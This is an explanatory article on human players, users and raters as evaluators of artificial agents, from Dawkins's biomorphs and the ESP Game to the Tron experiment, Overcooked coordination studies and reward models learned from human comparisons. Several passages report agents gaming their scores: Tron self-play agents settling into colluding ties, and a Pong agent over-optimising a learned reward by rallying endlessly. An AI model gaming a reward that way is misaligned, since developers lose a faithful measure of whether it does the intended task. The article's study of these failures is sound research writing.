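# Human players and users as evaluators of artificial agents: methods, quality, cost and consent

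## Why people are used to score artificial agents

An artificial agent is a program that acts, such as by playing a game, steering a robot or holding a conversation. Developers improve agents largely by trial and selection, so they need a score for each attempt. Some scores are easy to compute, such as whether a chess program won or how far a robot walked before it fell. There is no formula for how fun an opponent is to play against or how pleasant a chatbot is to talk to, but most people can judge these qualities fairly quickly. Developers therefore let people supply the score by playing against the agent, rating it, comparing two versions of it or continuing to use it. Anyone who does this is a human evaluator, whether or not they know it.

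The practice is about forty years old. It began with line drawings on a Macintosh, and companies now use it to shape chatbots.

### What a score does

Evolutionary computation is the simplest example of how a score is used. The programmer breeds solutions instead of designing them. The program holds a population of candidates, such as thirty robot controllers, each with a list of numbers for genes. In each round, or generation, a rule called the fitness function scores every candidate, and the program keeps the better ones as parents (selection). It then fills the next population with altered copies of those parents, made through small random changes (mutation) and often by combining the genes of two parents (crossover). The population drifts towards whatever the fitness function scores highly, whether or not the programmer intended it.

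An evolutionary algorithm uses only the values that its fitness function returns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021) explains that the function need not be smooth or even continuous, so long as it returns a value for every candidate. A person can therefore serve as the fitness function by scoring each candidate.

In reinforcement learning, the other main way to train an agent by trial, reward plays the same part. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a number. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward, usually counting later rewards for less. In the simplest case, the total over one complete attempt, or episode, of $T$ steps is $r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$, which can also serve as a fitness score. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes fitness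 as the reward over a full episode. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses this total to train an agent by running an episode with each of many slightly altered copies, then shifting the agent's parameters in the direction that earned more reward.

Reinforcement learning normally takes a reward at every step, so it needs many more scores than an evolutionary algorithm, which can work with one per candidate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) thought it would take far too much human time for a person to give rewards over hundreds or thousands of hours of an agent's experience. They used a reward model, which learns to predict human judgements, for most of the scoring.

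### Qualities that people recognise but cannot write down

Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward function would have to measure egg-scrambling from sensor readings, and a rough approximation can produce behaviour that scores well without doing what people want. They used human comparisons to teach a simulated hopping robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. People answered 900 questions about which of two short clips looked better, which took less than an hour, and did not have to perform a backflip or describe one in joint angles.

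Hearing aids present a different obstacle. Takagi pointed out in a 1998 survey, *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, that nobody knows precisely how another person hears, so only the wearer can say whether the device suits them.

An arm-wrestling robot from the same decade is the closest example to the problem of making a good opponent. Its developers began with control rules for winning, but then wanted the robot to feel like a human opponent. They already had a good score for winning, but it didn't measure how real the contest felt, which only the person wrestling the robot could judge. According to a much larger survey, *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2002), they reduced about 20,000 winning rules to eight and set out to evolve those eight further using that person's judgments.

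### Training and testing

Human judgements can be used to change an agent through training or only to measure it in testing. The same question ("which of these two is better?") can serve either purpose, so anyone reading about an evaluation has to find out how the answers were used.

Most of the experiments by Christiano and colleagues used simulated robot tasks and Atari games with a built-in score. They hid this score from the agent, trained it on people's comparisons, and then used the score to test it. The backflip had no built-in score, so the only test was for people to watch the result.

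Careless judging also does more harm in training than in testing. Somebody can correct a wrong test score later, but mistakes made during training affect which agent is produced, because selection favours whatever the judges reward.

### Who judges, and what counts as a judgement

Players take part for fun, for example by trying to beat a program on a website. Users come for a service, such as a chatbot's help with a letter. Paid raters do it for money. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues read a one- or two-sentence description, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair.

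Developers also differ in what they record. They may record the result of play. In the Tron experiment of the 1990s, for example, wins and losses against people on the internet helped decide which evolved programs survived. They may instead record a stated judgement, such as a rating out of ten or a pairwise comparison, in which a person chooses the better of two outputs. Or they may record a behavioural signal, which is an action they treat as a judgement, such as carrying on with a chat.

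These two groupings are independent, since a developer can pay someone to play and a user can press a thumbs-down button. The choice of signal matters a good deal because behaviour is harder to interpret than a stated judgement. Someone who gives a judgement is at least answering a question, whereas someone who closes a chat window may be bored or may have got what they came for.

### Biomorphs and the tired judge

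In 1986, the biologist Richard Dawkins used a person in place of a fitness function. He wanted to show readers of his book *The Blind Watchmaker* how much selection can achieve by accumulating small changes, so he wrote a program that bred "biomorphs", branching line figures. He recalls in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite* that nine numerical genes determined each figure's shape, and a mutation slightly raised or lowered a gene's value. The screen showed a parent surrounded by its offspring. The user didn't score the figures but clicked on one, which moved to the centre and produced a new brood. *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology* (Bullock, 2006) describes nine drawings on the screen, while a correction to Dawkins's recollection gives fourteen offspring. After enough clicks, the figures looked like insects or flowers.

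Interactive evolution is an evolutionary algorithm in which people choose which candidates reproduce. Artists used it first, then engineers. By 2002, Takagi had surveyed about 250 papers on subjects ranging from dresses and suspension bridges to police composite portraits.

A person may score the same sound differently on two hearings, but Takagi thought this inconsistency mattered little to a search guided by human scores. The search only has to reach a region where the person can no longer tell candidates apart, and simulations that included measured human inconsistency converged about as well as those without it. Fatigue was a bigger problem. A screen holds only so many pictures, and people must hear melodies one after another, so memory limits how many they can compare. Takagi estimated that people could manage at most ten to twenty generations. To reduce fatigue, researchers tried coarser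 scoring scales, programs that predicted the user's scores, and a jazz system that took judgments while the tune was still playing. One group ran an automatic search and brought in a person every hundredth generation.

The ceiling has hardly moved. Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, bred small virtual creatures of soft and rigid blocks to move "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly". Their procedure is a complete round of evolution by pairwise comparison:

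1. Draw two of the thirty creatures at random and show them one above the other.
2. Make the winner a parent, and repeat until there are thirty parents.
3. Cross some parents (with a probability of 5 per cent) and mutate each gene with a probability of 1 per cent. The result is the next generation.

Nine students each made 600 choices over twenty generations and wrote a reason after each choice. Most found the task both interesting and burdensome, and they became more tired and less focused. The researchers also ran the same evolution for fifty generations with an AI model as the judge. Its opening choices matched the students' 62 per cent of the time for "weirdly" and 43 per cent for "adorably", where chance would give 50. The final creatures from the human and AI runs still looked broadly alike. This is encouraging, but there were only three human runs per word.

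How quickly people tire depends heavily on who they are and what they are looking at. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) reports on people with paralysis who judged videos of an assistive robot. They made about 41 comparisons before a thirty-minute cut-off, roughly one every 44 seconds, and became severely fatigued. One participant was still so tired during the next task that its result was skewed too. Designers now take fatigue into account. In *Improving through Interaction* (2026), people who taught a robot arm to hand over a cup or a spoon ranked only three movements at a time, to reduce the load on their working memory.

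### The ESP Game

If one person tires after a few hundred judgements, a developer can recruit more people but must give them a reason to take part. In a game with a purpose, people take part because they enjoy playing, and their play produces useful work as a side effect.

The best-known example concerned picture labels rather than agents. In 2003, computers could not tell what was in a photograph, and paying people to caption every image on the web was not feasible. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes a solution called the ESP Game, which pairs two strangers at random and shows both the same image. The players cannot communicate, and each types guesses at what the other is typing. When both have typed the same word, it becomes a label for the image, and they score points and move on to the next one. A pair can label up to fifteen images in two and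 a half minutes.

The two players have only the picture in common, so describing it is the easiest way to match, even though no rule requires it. Their agreement is thus used in place of the missing formula. Words that earlier pairs agreed on become "taboo" for that image, so later pairs tend to choose more specific words than "man" or "picture".

Von Ahn and Dabbish's image-labelling game dealt with fatigue very well. In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels, about 93 per player. People who got tired of playing could leave and others took their place, but over 80 per cent played on more than one date, and 33 people played more than a thousand games each. Von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that 5,000 people playing around the clock could put one label on each of the 425 million images then in Google's index in 31 days.

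Quality is the first difficulty with using a crowd of strangers. In von Ahn and Dabbish's image-labelling game, players could have agreed through a website to type "a" for every image. To counter this, von Ahn and Dabbish paired players at random and checked that partners had different internet addresses. If the average time to agreement suddenly dropped, they could also replace live partners with recorded ones from earlier games. To test the labels, they showed fifteen people who had not played twenty images with six labels each. On average, these participants judged that five of the six labels would help describe the image to someone who could not see it. Fewer than 2 per cent of the labels had nothing to do with the picture.

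When a game rewards two players for agreeing, their agreement is weaker evidence of quality than it looks. Vojnovic and Weber (2009) described a program that played the ESP Game without looking at the image. It guessed the next label from the labels already there, much as a person might try "blue" after seeing "sky" on the taboo list. It matched its human partner on 69 per cent of images, and on 81 per cent of those with at least one taboo word. The labels were correct, but players who want points choose obvious words, and *Rethinking the ESP Game* concludes that such labels add little information.

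Cost is harder to see in a game because players are not paid wages. EduTech Wiki's *ESP game* (2013) reports that Google bought a licence in 2006 to run its own version of the ESP game and closed that version in September 2011. Techdirt's *Google Takes On ESP Game, But Needs Some Marketing Help* called the arrangement free labour from people who did "not even realize" they were providing it.

That remark is also about consent. Von Ahn and Dabbish openly presented people's lack of awareness as a selling point, asking in their paper, "what if people labeled images without realizing they were doing so?" Labelling a picture unknowingly is a small matter, but the same design can collect judgements that people might care about more. The study of virtual creatures had an ethics review, and the students who judged the creatures gave written consent before they started. Even so, the researchers did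 not tell them that the experiment involved evolution, so the students chose parents 600 times without knowing it.

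## Training agents by having people play against them

Some years before the ESP Game used people's play to label pictures, four computer scientists at Brandeis University used play as a fitness function for evolved programs. In their Tron experiment of September 1997, visitors to a website played a simple video game against the programs. In *The Internet as a Virtual Ecology*, Funes, Sklar and colleagues (1997) hoped that the internet's millions of users would solve the problem of judges getting tired.

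### How the Tron experiment worked

The game came from the 1982 film *Tron*. Two players move across the screen at a constant speed, turn only at right angles and leave solid walls behind them. Whoever hits a wall loses. Each agent was a short program that read the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, then turned left, turned right or went straight. It had no information about where its opponent was heading, while the person could see the whole screen.

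The researchers kept two populations. A foreground population of 100 agents played against people. A background population of 1,000 trained by self-play, which means that agents play against each other or against copies of themselves. One generation went like this:

1. Whenever a visitor asked for a game, the server sent one of the 100 foreground agents at random and recorded who won.
2. The generation ended once every new agent had played at least ten games and every survivor from earlier generations at least five.
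3. The server ranked the 100 agents by fitness and removed the worst ten.
4. Meanwhile, the background computer started from 1,000 random programs and played each one against a training set of 25 agents. It replaced the worse half with offspring of the better half, then repeated the process. Fifteen of the 25 training opponents were the agents with the best records against people.
5. The ten best background agents filled the empty places in the foreground.

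Ten new agents played ten games each and ninety survivors played five each, so untested agents played 100 of the 550 games, or about 18 per cent. This was a compromise, because visitors who kept meeting very weak opponents might leave, but the researchers could only find out how good a new agent was by letting people play against it.

### The fitness formula

The number of wins would have been a poor score, because agents could not choose their opponents. One might meet five beginners and another five experts. The researchers therefore compared each agent's record against a person with that person's record against all agents:

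$$F(a) = \sum_{h:\,p(h,a)>0} \left( \frac{l(h,a)}{p(h,a)} - \frac{l(h)}{p(h)} \right)\left(1 - e^{-p(h)/10}\right)$$

Here $F(a)$ is the fitness of agent $a$, and the sum runs over every human $h$ who has played it. Each human played $p(h,a)$ games against the agent and lost $l(h,a)$ of them. Against all agents, the human played $p(h)$ games and lost $l(h)$.

Suppose someone has played 20 games and lost 8, including both games against agent $a$. The person has lost 40 per cent of games overall and 100 per cent of games against this agent, a difference of 0.6. The second bracket is $1 - e^{-2}$, or about 0.865, so this person adds 0.6 × 0.865 = 0.52 to the agent's fitness. An agent gains no fitness from beating someone who always loses.

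The second bracket gives less weight to people who have played only a few games, because their average is a poor measure of how good they are. If someone has played two games, losing to agent $a$ and beating another agent, the difference is 0.5 and the weight is 0.18, so agent $a$ gains 0.09. Someone who has played a single game adds nothing, because their result in that game is also their average and the difference is zero.

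The formula adds points up instead of averaging them, a fault that took a long time to show. An agent could build up a high score simply by lasting. An agent that did 5 percentage points better than average against each of 200 regular players would collect about 10 points. A new agent that beat ten people like the one in the example would have about 5, even if it had never lost. In *From the Red Queen Effect to Statistical Fitness*, part of his doctoral thesis, Funes describes how a group of long-lived, slightly-better-than-average agents blocked stronger newcomers in this way.

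For about 50,000 games, or months of human play at a few hundred games a day, selection brought no improvement. Funes then switched to a paired-comparison method, which estimates each player's strength from all wins and losses, taking into account who played whom. The server now ranked every agent that had ever played, including retired ones, and kept the top 90. Funes reports in *New Fitness Measure for the Main Population* that the system began to improve again.

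### A moving target

In the first 82 days, people played 37,295 games. The agents' win rate rose from about 28 per cent to 55 per cent, but it fluctuated widely. One dip was mostly due to a single visitor who played a great many games.

The rise understates how much the agents improved, because people also got better quickly over their first few games. An agent that never changed would have won less and less often against the same person. To separate the two effects, the researchers looked only at the first ten games of each person who had played at least ten. They assumed that new players were equally good on average whenever they arrived. On this measure, the agents' win rate rose from about 40 per cent to nearly 74 per cent. If the earliest players were keener gamers than later ones, some of that rise would come from the change in players.

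In his thesis (*Human Behavior*), Funes found that the 78 people who had played at least 400 games improved, on average, from a strength of −2.4 in their first game to −0.8 in their 400th. The whole system of agents needed about 100,000 games against people to make the same gain. The human population did not improve, however, because beginners kept arriving. These beginners were useful, at least early on, because experts beat every weak agent, so only games against beginners could show which weak agents were better than others.

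Funes reports in *Evolution as Learning* that the system at first ranked below 70 per cent of its players and later rose into the top 5 per cent. In his discussion, *Human-Machine Coevolution*, he puts its final level at the top 3 per cent.

### Whether the people were necessary

In early trials, Funes and his colleagues had tried using self-play to supply all the games, but the agents often stopped fighting. Each wound itself into a tight spiral as far as possible from the other, and the game ended in a tie with half a point each. In *Initial Experiment*, Funes calls this "live and let live" and treats it as collusion, although nobody programmed the agents to cooperate. An agent that attacked risked losing its half point, so selection could preserve the spirals without any agent learning to play well. People who want to win don't settle for a tie, so an agent that can only spiral will lose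 to them.

Later, with a better set-up for self-play, Funes ran a control experiment to find out whether the people had made a difference. He evolved agents for 600 generations without any human games. From these he took ten agents, each the best of its generation, and measured them against 90 reference agents that had done well against people. He then put the ten on the website and let people play them. Funes, in *Test Against Humans*, gives the results:

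| Wins against the reference agents (%) | Share of all ranked agents with a worse record against people (%) |
|---:|---:|
| 10.0 | 0.1 |
| 46.7 | 80.6 |
| 54.4 | 59.7 |
| 61.1 | 80.0 |
| 63.3 | 70.5 |
| 66.7 | 67.8 |
| 70.0 | 60.0 |
| 75.6 | 40.7 |
| 78.9 | 80.3 |
| 96.7 | 77.2 |

The agent that lost to nearly all the reference agents also did very badly against people. Among the other nine agents, results against programs had almost no relation to results against people. The agent that won 96.7 per cent of its games against other programs did slightly worse against people than the one that won 46.7 per cent.

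The table covers only ten agents, and eight of them did better against people than most ranked agents. Self-play could therefore produce decent players, but its scores did not show which ones they were. Picking out the good ones is a narrower job for people than training agents from scratch, and it is the job they had in the main experiment. The background computer bred all the new agents, and visitors' games decided which of them stayed.

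### Why most game agents now train by self-play

The Tron experiment used machine games as well as games against people, mainly because machine games were faster. Each background generation consisted of 25,000 machine games and took about an hour, while people played a few hundred games a day. Machine games therefore outnumbered games against people by more than a thousand to one.

The gap in speed between live and simulated play is now far wider. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online war game in which two armies search for each other's base on a partly hidden map. Each turn takes half a second in a browser, while their simulator can run more than 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor. The agent trained for seven days on four processors, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for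 a loss, and used no human games. It played people only in the test, where it won 946 of 1,147 rated games on the public site.

Self-play is fast, but it can end in spirals or in populations that wander without improving, as Funes saw in his control experiment. Developers now have several ways to prevent this. AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, trained against a league that included opponents meant to exploit its weaknesses. Straka and colleagues used only the current agent as its own opponent, but began with the two bases a few steps apart, because random play almost never reaches a distant base and so gives the agent nothing to learn from. For the finished games, they used an average of the agent's parameters over about the last thousand rounds of training, reasoning that it would keep some skill against styles of play that the newest version no longer met.

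This approach took longer to work for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of 40 pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, found that self-play can cycle through the same strategies unless the size of each training update is matched to the strength of a term that restrains the agent's changes. Their program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars to train and beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

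Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had twenty games over three weeks to look for a weakness. In the Tron experiment, practice gave people a growing advantage over any fixed agent, but it was not enough for Niemeijer to win the match.

All these agents trained only to win. As with the arm-wrestling robot, that score leaves out whether they are enjoyable to play against.

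### Partners instead of opponents

Self-play is much less reliable when the agent has to work with a person than when it plays against one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the best possible opponent and chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points. If the person makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses a move that will earn both players 8 points if the person replies correctly. If the person makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the game. An agent trained only with perfect partners can therefore do badly when a teammate makes mistakes, even though an opponent's mistakes don't hurt it.

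Conventions cause a second problem. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players can see everyone's cards except their own and help one another with a limited number of hints. Agents that trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play. The convention works between those agents, but a human partner would have no reason to guess it.

Self-play also gives cooperative agents little reason to try new strategies. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) note that each side in a competitive game gains by exploiting the other's habits, which keeps producing new situations to learn from. In a cooperative game, once two partners have found a way of working together that succeeds, neither gains by changing its behavior alone. The Tron spirals were stable in the same way,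 even though the game was meant to be competitive.

Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* to test how much this matters to people. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, and both receive the same reward. The researchers compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained within a population of other agents, and agents trained with a model that imitated people. They built this model from about 16 recorded games between two humans in each kitchen.

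Sixty people then played in five kitchens, and each person played with only one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation of people scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. The self-play agents had rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually relied on everyone moving in the same direction, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on the task. When a person came the other way, the two collided repeatedly until the person gave way.

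The difference was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this was because people adapt. After a few collisions, a person learns which way the agent goes and keeps out of its path. In the kitchen, people made the agent look better by learning to work around its faults. Human learning also affected the scores in Tron, but there it made the agents look worse because players learned to beat them.

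### Whether partners need human data

It was unclear why imitating people had helped. The agent may have learned something about human behaviour, or an erratic partner may simply have put it in more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely but proposed testing it by training one agent on a very wide range of kitchens.

Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ different *Overcooked* kitchens, and they trained an agent by self-play on a stream of them, without human data. With real people, it scored higher than agents that had trained with varied partners in a single kitchen, and people rated it better at cooperating than any other agent in the study. An agent that trains in a new kitchen every time cannot rely on a memorised route, so it has to learn more general habits. This is good evidence that variety explains at least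 part of the earlier result. *Overcooked* may also exaggerate how much of the difficulty lies in understanding a partner. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that agents can fail because a partner's slightly different timing puts them in a position they have never seen, and proposes a harder version of the game.

Training in varied kitchens is still not enough. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained several agents by Jha's method and found that the agents had formed different conventions. In one position in the ring-shaped kitchen, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise, the same disagreement that had caused collisions in 2019. The researchers then trained a new agent in varied kitchens with six such agents as partners, saved at early, middle and late stages of training so that they included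 beginners as well as experts. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner.

The researchers then recruited 73 people, each of whom played one game with each of six kinds of agent. The new agent earned the most, and players rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. Neither this agent nor Jha's needed any human games for training, so the role of people in this research has shifted from training agents to testing them, much as it has in competitive games.

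People are harder to replace in testing than in training. In a trial with 40 people, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that teams of a person and an agent generally scored lower than teams of two agents, which it attributes to people's varying experience with the game. Testing agents only with other agents would not have shown this difference.

Researchers often test agents with imitations of people because this is cheaper than testing with real people. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built such stand-ins for Hanabi. Agents can average 24.61 points out of 25 in this game with copies of themselves and still play badly with strangers. The researchers first trained the stand-ins to copy the moves in more than 100,000 human games, then improved them through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the human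 style of play. Other researchers can test an agent in 1,000 games with these stand-ins. Arranging that many games with people would be very expensive.

But an imitation player can only represent the people it was copied from. All the Hanabi games came from one website, whose players follow a shared set of conventions, so a good score shows that an agent can play with members of that community. In *Overcooked*, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how pairs divided the cooking and the deliveries in games played by imitation players and by real people, and found that people worked in ways the imitations never did. An agent could therefore pass every test with the imitations and still fail with someone who works in one of those ways.

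A large language model may look like a better substitute because it has learned from so much human writing. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models choose what people find obvious when partners cannot communicate, the skill that ESP Game players used to agree on a word. The models were often strikingly good at coordinating, but the researchers warn against assuming that the models share the culture and perception that make a choice obvious to people.

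## Training agents from ratings and comparisons

A game produces a winner without asking anyone's opinion. Developers who rely on opinions must decide what to show people, whether to ask for a score or a comparison, how many people should judge each item, and how to combine their answers. These decisions can change which candidates are kept even when everyone's opinions stay the same.

Lehman and Miikkulainen, in *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, made all four decisions in a small experiment with a known price. They bred greyscale images by interactive evolution and paid strangers to do the judging on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Each image came from a small neural network that calculated the brightness of every pixel from its position, and mutation altered the network. One run went like this:

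1. The program uploaded a task showing the nine images of the current generation.
2. Five people each rated all nine images for aesthetic appeal, from 1 to 5, and received $0.05.
3. The program used the ratings to choose parents and bred nine new images.
4. It stopped after ten generations.

Each run took 50 completed tasks, cost $2.50 in payments and produced 450 ratings. The researchers ran four versions of the experiment ten times each and paid for more ratings to check the results. In total, 726 people completed 2,300 evaluations, for $115.

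### What to show and what to ask

Lehman and Miikkulainen showed people one generation of images per task, which is what a single user of interactive evolution normally sees at each step. They could instead have shown one image per task or asked one person to guide several generations. Showing a whole generation lets people compare its images, and the tasks are short enough for people to come and go. Of the 620 people who worked on evolving images, 419 completed only one task, so they never saw what their ratings led to.

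When people judge movement, the developer also has to decide how much of it to show. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. Single frames would have required many more comparisons to get the same results, because people took a while to understand even the shortest clip. Longer clips were more informative per comparison but less informative per frame. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

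Lehman and Miikkulainen asked people to score images rather than pick a favourite. Each task gave them nine numbers instead of one, and they could compare scores across generations and runs. They also wanted scoring to make people think harder about each image.

Scores are unreliable when people don't keep their scale steady. One person's 4 may be another person's 3, and someone who has just seen several good images may mark the next one more harshly. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested both methods with answers calculated from each task's true score, which removes human inconsistency. Comparisons still worked much better for simulated robots, where the size of the rewards varied widely, but neither method was consistently better for Atari games.

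A comparison can let evaluators decline to choose. In the study by Christiano and colleagues, people could call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each. They could also say they were unable to compare the clips, and the program then discarded the pair.

Because taste varies, Lehman and Miikkulainen had five people judge each generation. The same money would have paid for 50 generations with one rater each, but each generation would then have followed one person's taste, and the next rater might have undone the previous one's work. They used ten people per task to check the finished images, where spending more made sense because no later generation could correct a mistake.

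### Combining the answers

In preliminary experiments, Lehman and Miikkulainen found that counting how many people had rated an image highest worked better than averaging the five ratings. Many of the interesting images divided people, so averaging favoured mediocre images that most people found acceptable.

An invented example with three images shows the difference:

| Image | Marks from the five raters | Average | First places |
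|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mask | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Landscape | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Stripes | 3, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 2.8 | 0 |

The landscape has the higher average rating, but three of the five people like the mask best. Lehman and Miikkulainen chose parents in proportion to how many people liked each one best, so they would choose the mask about three-fifths of the time and the landscape about two-fifths. Both would probably have offspring, and the next generation could develop in two directions.

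Counting only first places also loses information. An image that everyone ranks second gets no offspring, and the count ignores how strongly two of the raters dislike the mask. This is acceptable in a search for striking pictures, since people who dislike one can look at another. It would be a bad rule for a chatbot that has to serve all five people, because two very poor conversations may matter more than three excellent ones.

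### Saving people for the later rounds

A run that starts with random networks wastes some of its human ratings on dull images. Lehman and Miikkulainen therefore tried starting with images that a program had already selected. The program measured features such as symmetry, brightness and how far the image file could be compressed, then estimated how rare each combination of features was. The researchers treated rare combinations as impressive, reasoning that they are probably hard to make.

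To test whether seeding helped, the researchers had ten people rate the favourite images from the first and last generations of both kinds of run, shown in random order. At the start, people rated the program's images higher than the random ones. After ten generations of human selection, they rated the images from the seeded runs significantly higher than both the program's own images and the final images from the unseeded runs. Seeding therefore produced better images for the same $2.50.

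The researchers then used paid ratings to test their decision to build networks from several kinds of mathematical function, some of which produce repeating or symmetrical patterns. When they allowed only one kind, people liked the final images significantly less. Without the ratings, a designer could have guessed this only by relying on their own taste.

In the last experiment, people rated arrangements of the same four pictures on a page. The task was deliberately dull, to test whether payment could replace enjoyment. The arrangements still improved significantly between the first and tenth generations.

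### Volunteers who chose for themselves

Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, used the same kind of network to evolve images but relied on volunteers. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes how the site avoided having to combine people's opinions. Earlier systems had often averaged many people's choices and produced images that did not necessarily please any of them. On Picbreeder, a visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents and repeated this until they had something worth publishing. Anyone else could then "branch" the published image by evolving a copy in a new direction, which left the original unchanged. Two people who disagreed about an image could therefore make separate branches.

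Branching also made fatigue less of a problem. People spent an average of 20 generations on an image before publishing it, about the most that Takagi thought one person could manage. Because they usually started from someone else's work, the average published image had 151 generations behind it. But longer breeding did not make images more popular. The top-rated images averaged 154 generations, and the correlation between generations and ratings was only 0.09.

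*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) attributes Picbreeder's success partly to setting no specific objective and encouraging people to follow whatever interested them. This makes the method unsuitable for a developer who needs a particular result. Lehman and Miikkulainen point out that a company may also want to keep its designs private, while Picbreeder depended on users being able to see and continue each other's work.

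Volunteers also contributed judgements unevenly, so a site with many visitors can still mostly reflect the taste of a few enthusiasts. Picbreeder had more than 85,000 visits in three years, but just over 500 people registered, and most visitors only looked. One person published more than 2,500 of the roughly 7,500 images. The ten most prolific users, about 2 per cent of registered users, published over half of the top-rated images.

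### Teaching a model to predict the judge

In both systems, a person had to look at every generation. Reward models, like the one behind the simulated backflip, made it practical to use human judgement to train agents that need far more practice.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, an early method in which a trainer watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a button. The agent learns to predict these signals and takes the action it expects to earn the most approval, so it can keep acting when the trainer stops responding. But the trainer still has to watch the agent live. Knox and Stone also suspected, but did not test, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the same action earns less praise later.

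Christiano and colleagues replaced live approval with comparisons of recorded clips. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent practised, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn more reward from the reward model.
2. The program picked pairs of clips from this practice and sent them to a person, who chose the better one.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

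The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number, and the clip's score $r$ is the total. To turn two scores into a prediction of which clip the person will choose, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for working out competitors' strengths from pairwise results, which public voting sites also use to rank chatbots. The reward model learns by reducing this loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the person's choice:

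$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives one clip 2 points and another 1 point. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a probability of $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73, that the person will prefer the first clip. If the person does, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person prefers the second clip, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. In both cases, training raises the score of the chosen clip and lowers the other, but the adjustment is about 2.7 times as strong after the wrong prediction as after the right one.

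The predictions depend only on the differences between clips' scores. Adding 100 points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so a reward of 5 can't be interpreted on its own.

People sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that each answer was random. Every answer then has a probability of at least 5 per cent, so the loss from a single mistake cannot exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.

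### What a few hundred comparisons bought

These are the main tasks and results that Christiano and colleagues reported in 2017:

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Usually close to training on the true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most games, but the agent never passed the first level of Qbert |
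| Simulated robot runs on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Car keeps level with traffic in the racing game Enduro | about 1,300 | Stayed almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes of background confused it |

The researchers made the comparisons themselves for the last two tasks and for the backflip. Because they knew how the system worked, these results are weaker evidence of what ordinary raters could achieve. Contractors who did not know the system made the comparisons for most of the other tasks.

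Human judgements were usually slightly less effective than the same number of answers calculated from the true score, but on some tasks they were more effective. In the ordinary version of Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely passes another car, so it learns very little from the built-in score at first. People tended to prefer clips in which the agent was getting closer to passing, and the agent trained on their choices beat one trained on the built-in score with a standard method.

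People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took people about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. Because the two costs were so close, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons much further.

Learning from a small sample of judgements is risky because the agent trains against a reward model that imitates people's judgements, not against the people themselves. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what mattered in later play. In Pong, a simple tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. This is an example of over-optimisation, which means training so hard on a measure of quality that the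 measure rises while quality does not. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped because people could judge the agent's new behaviour and correct the reward model.

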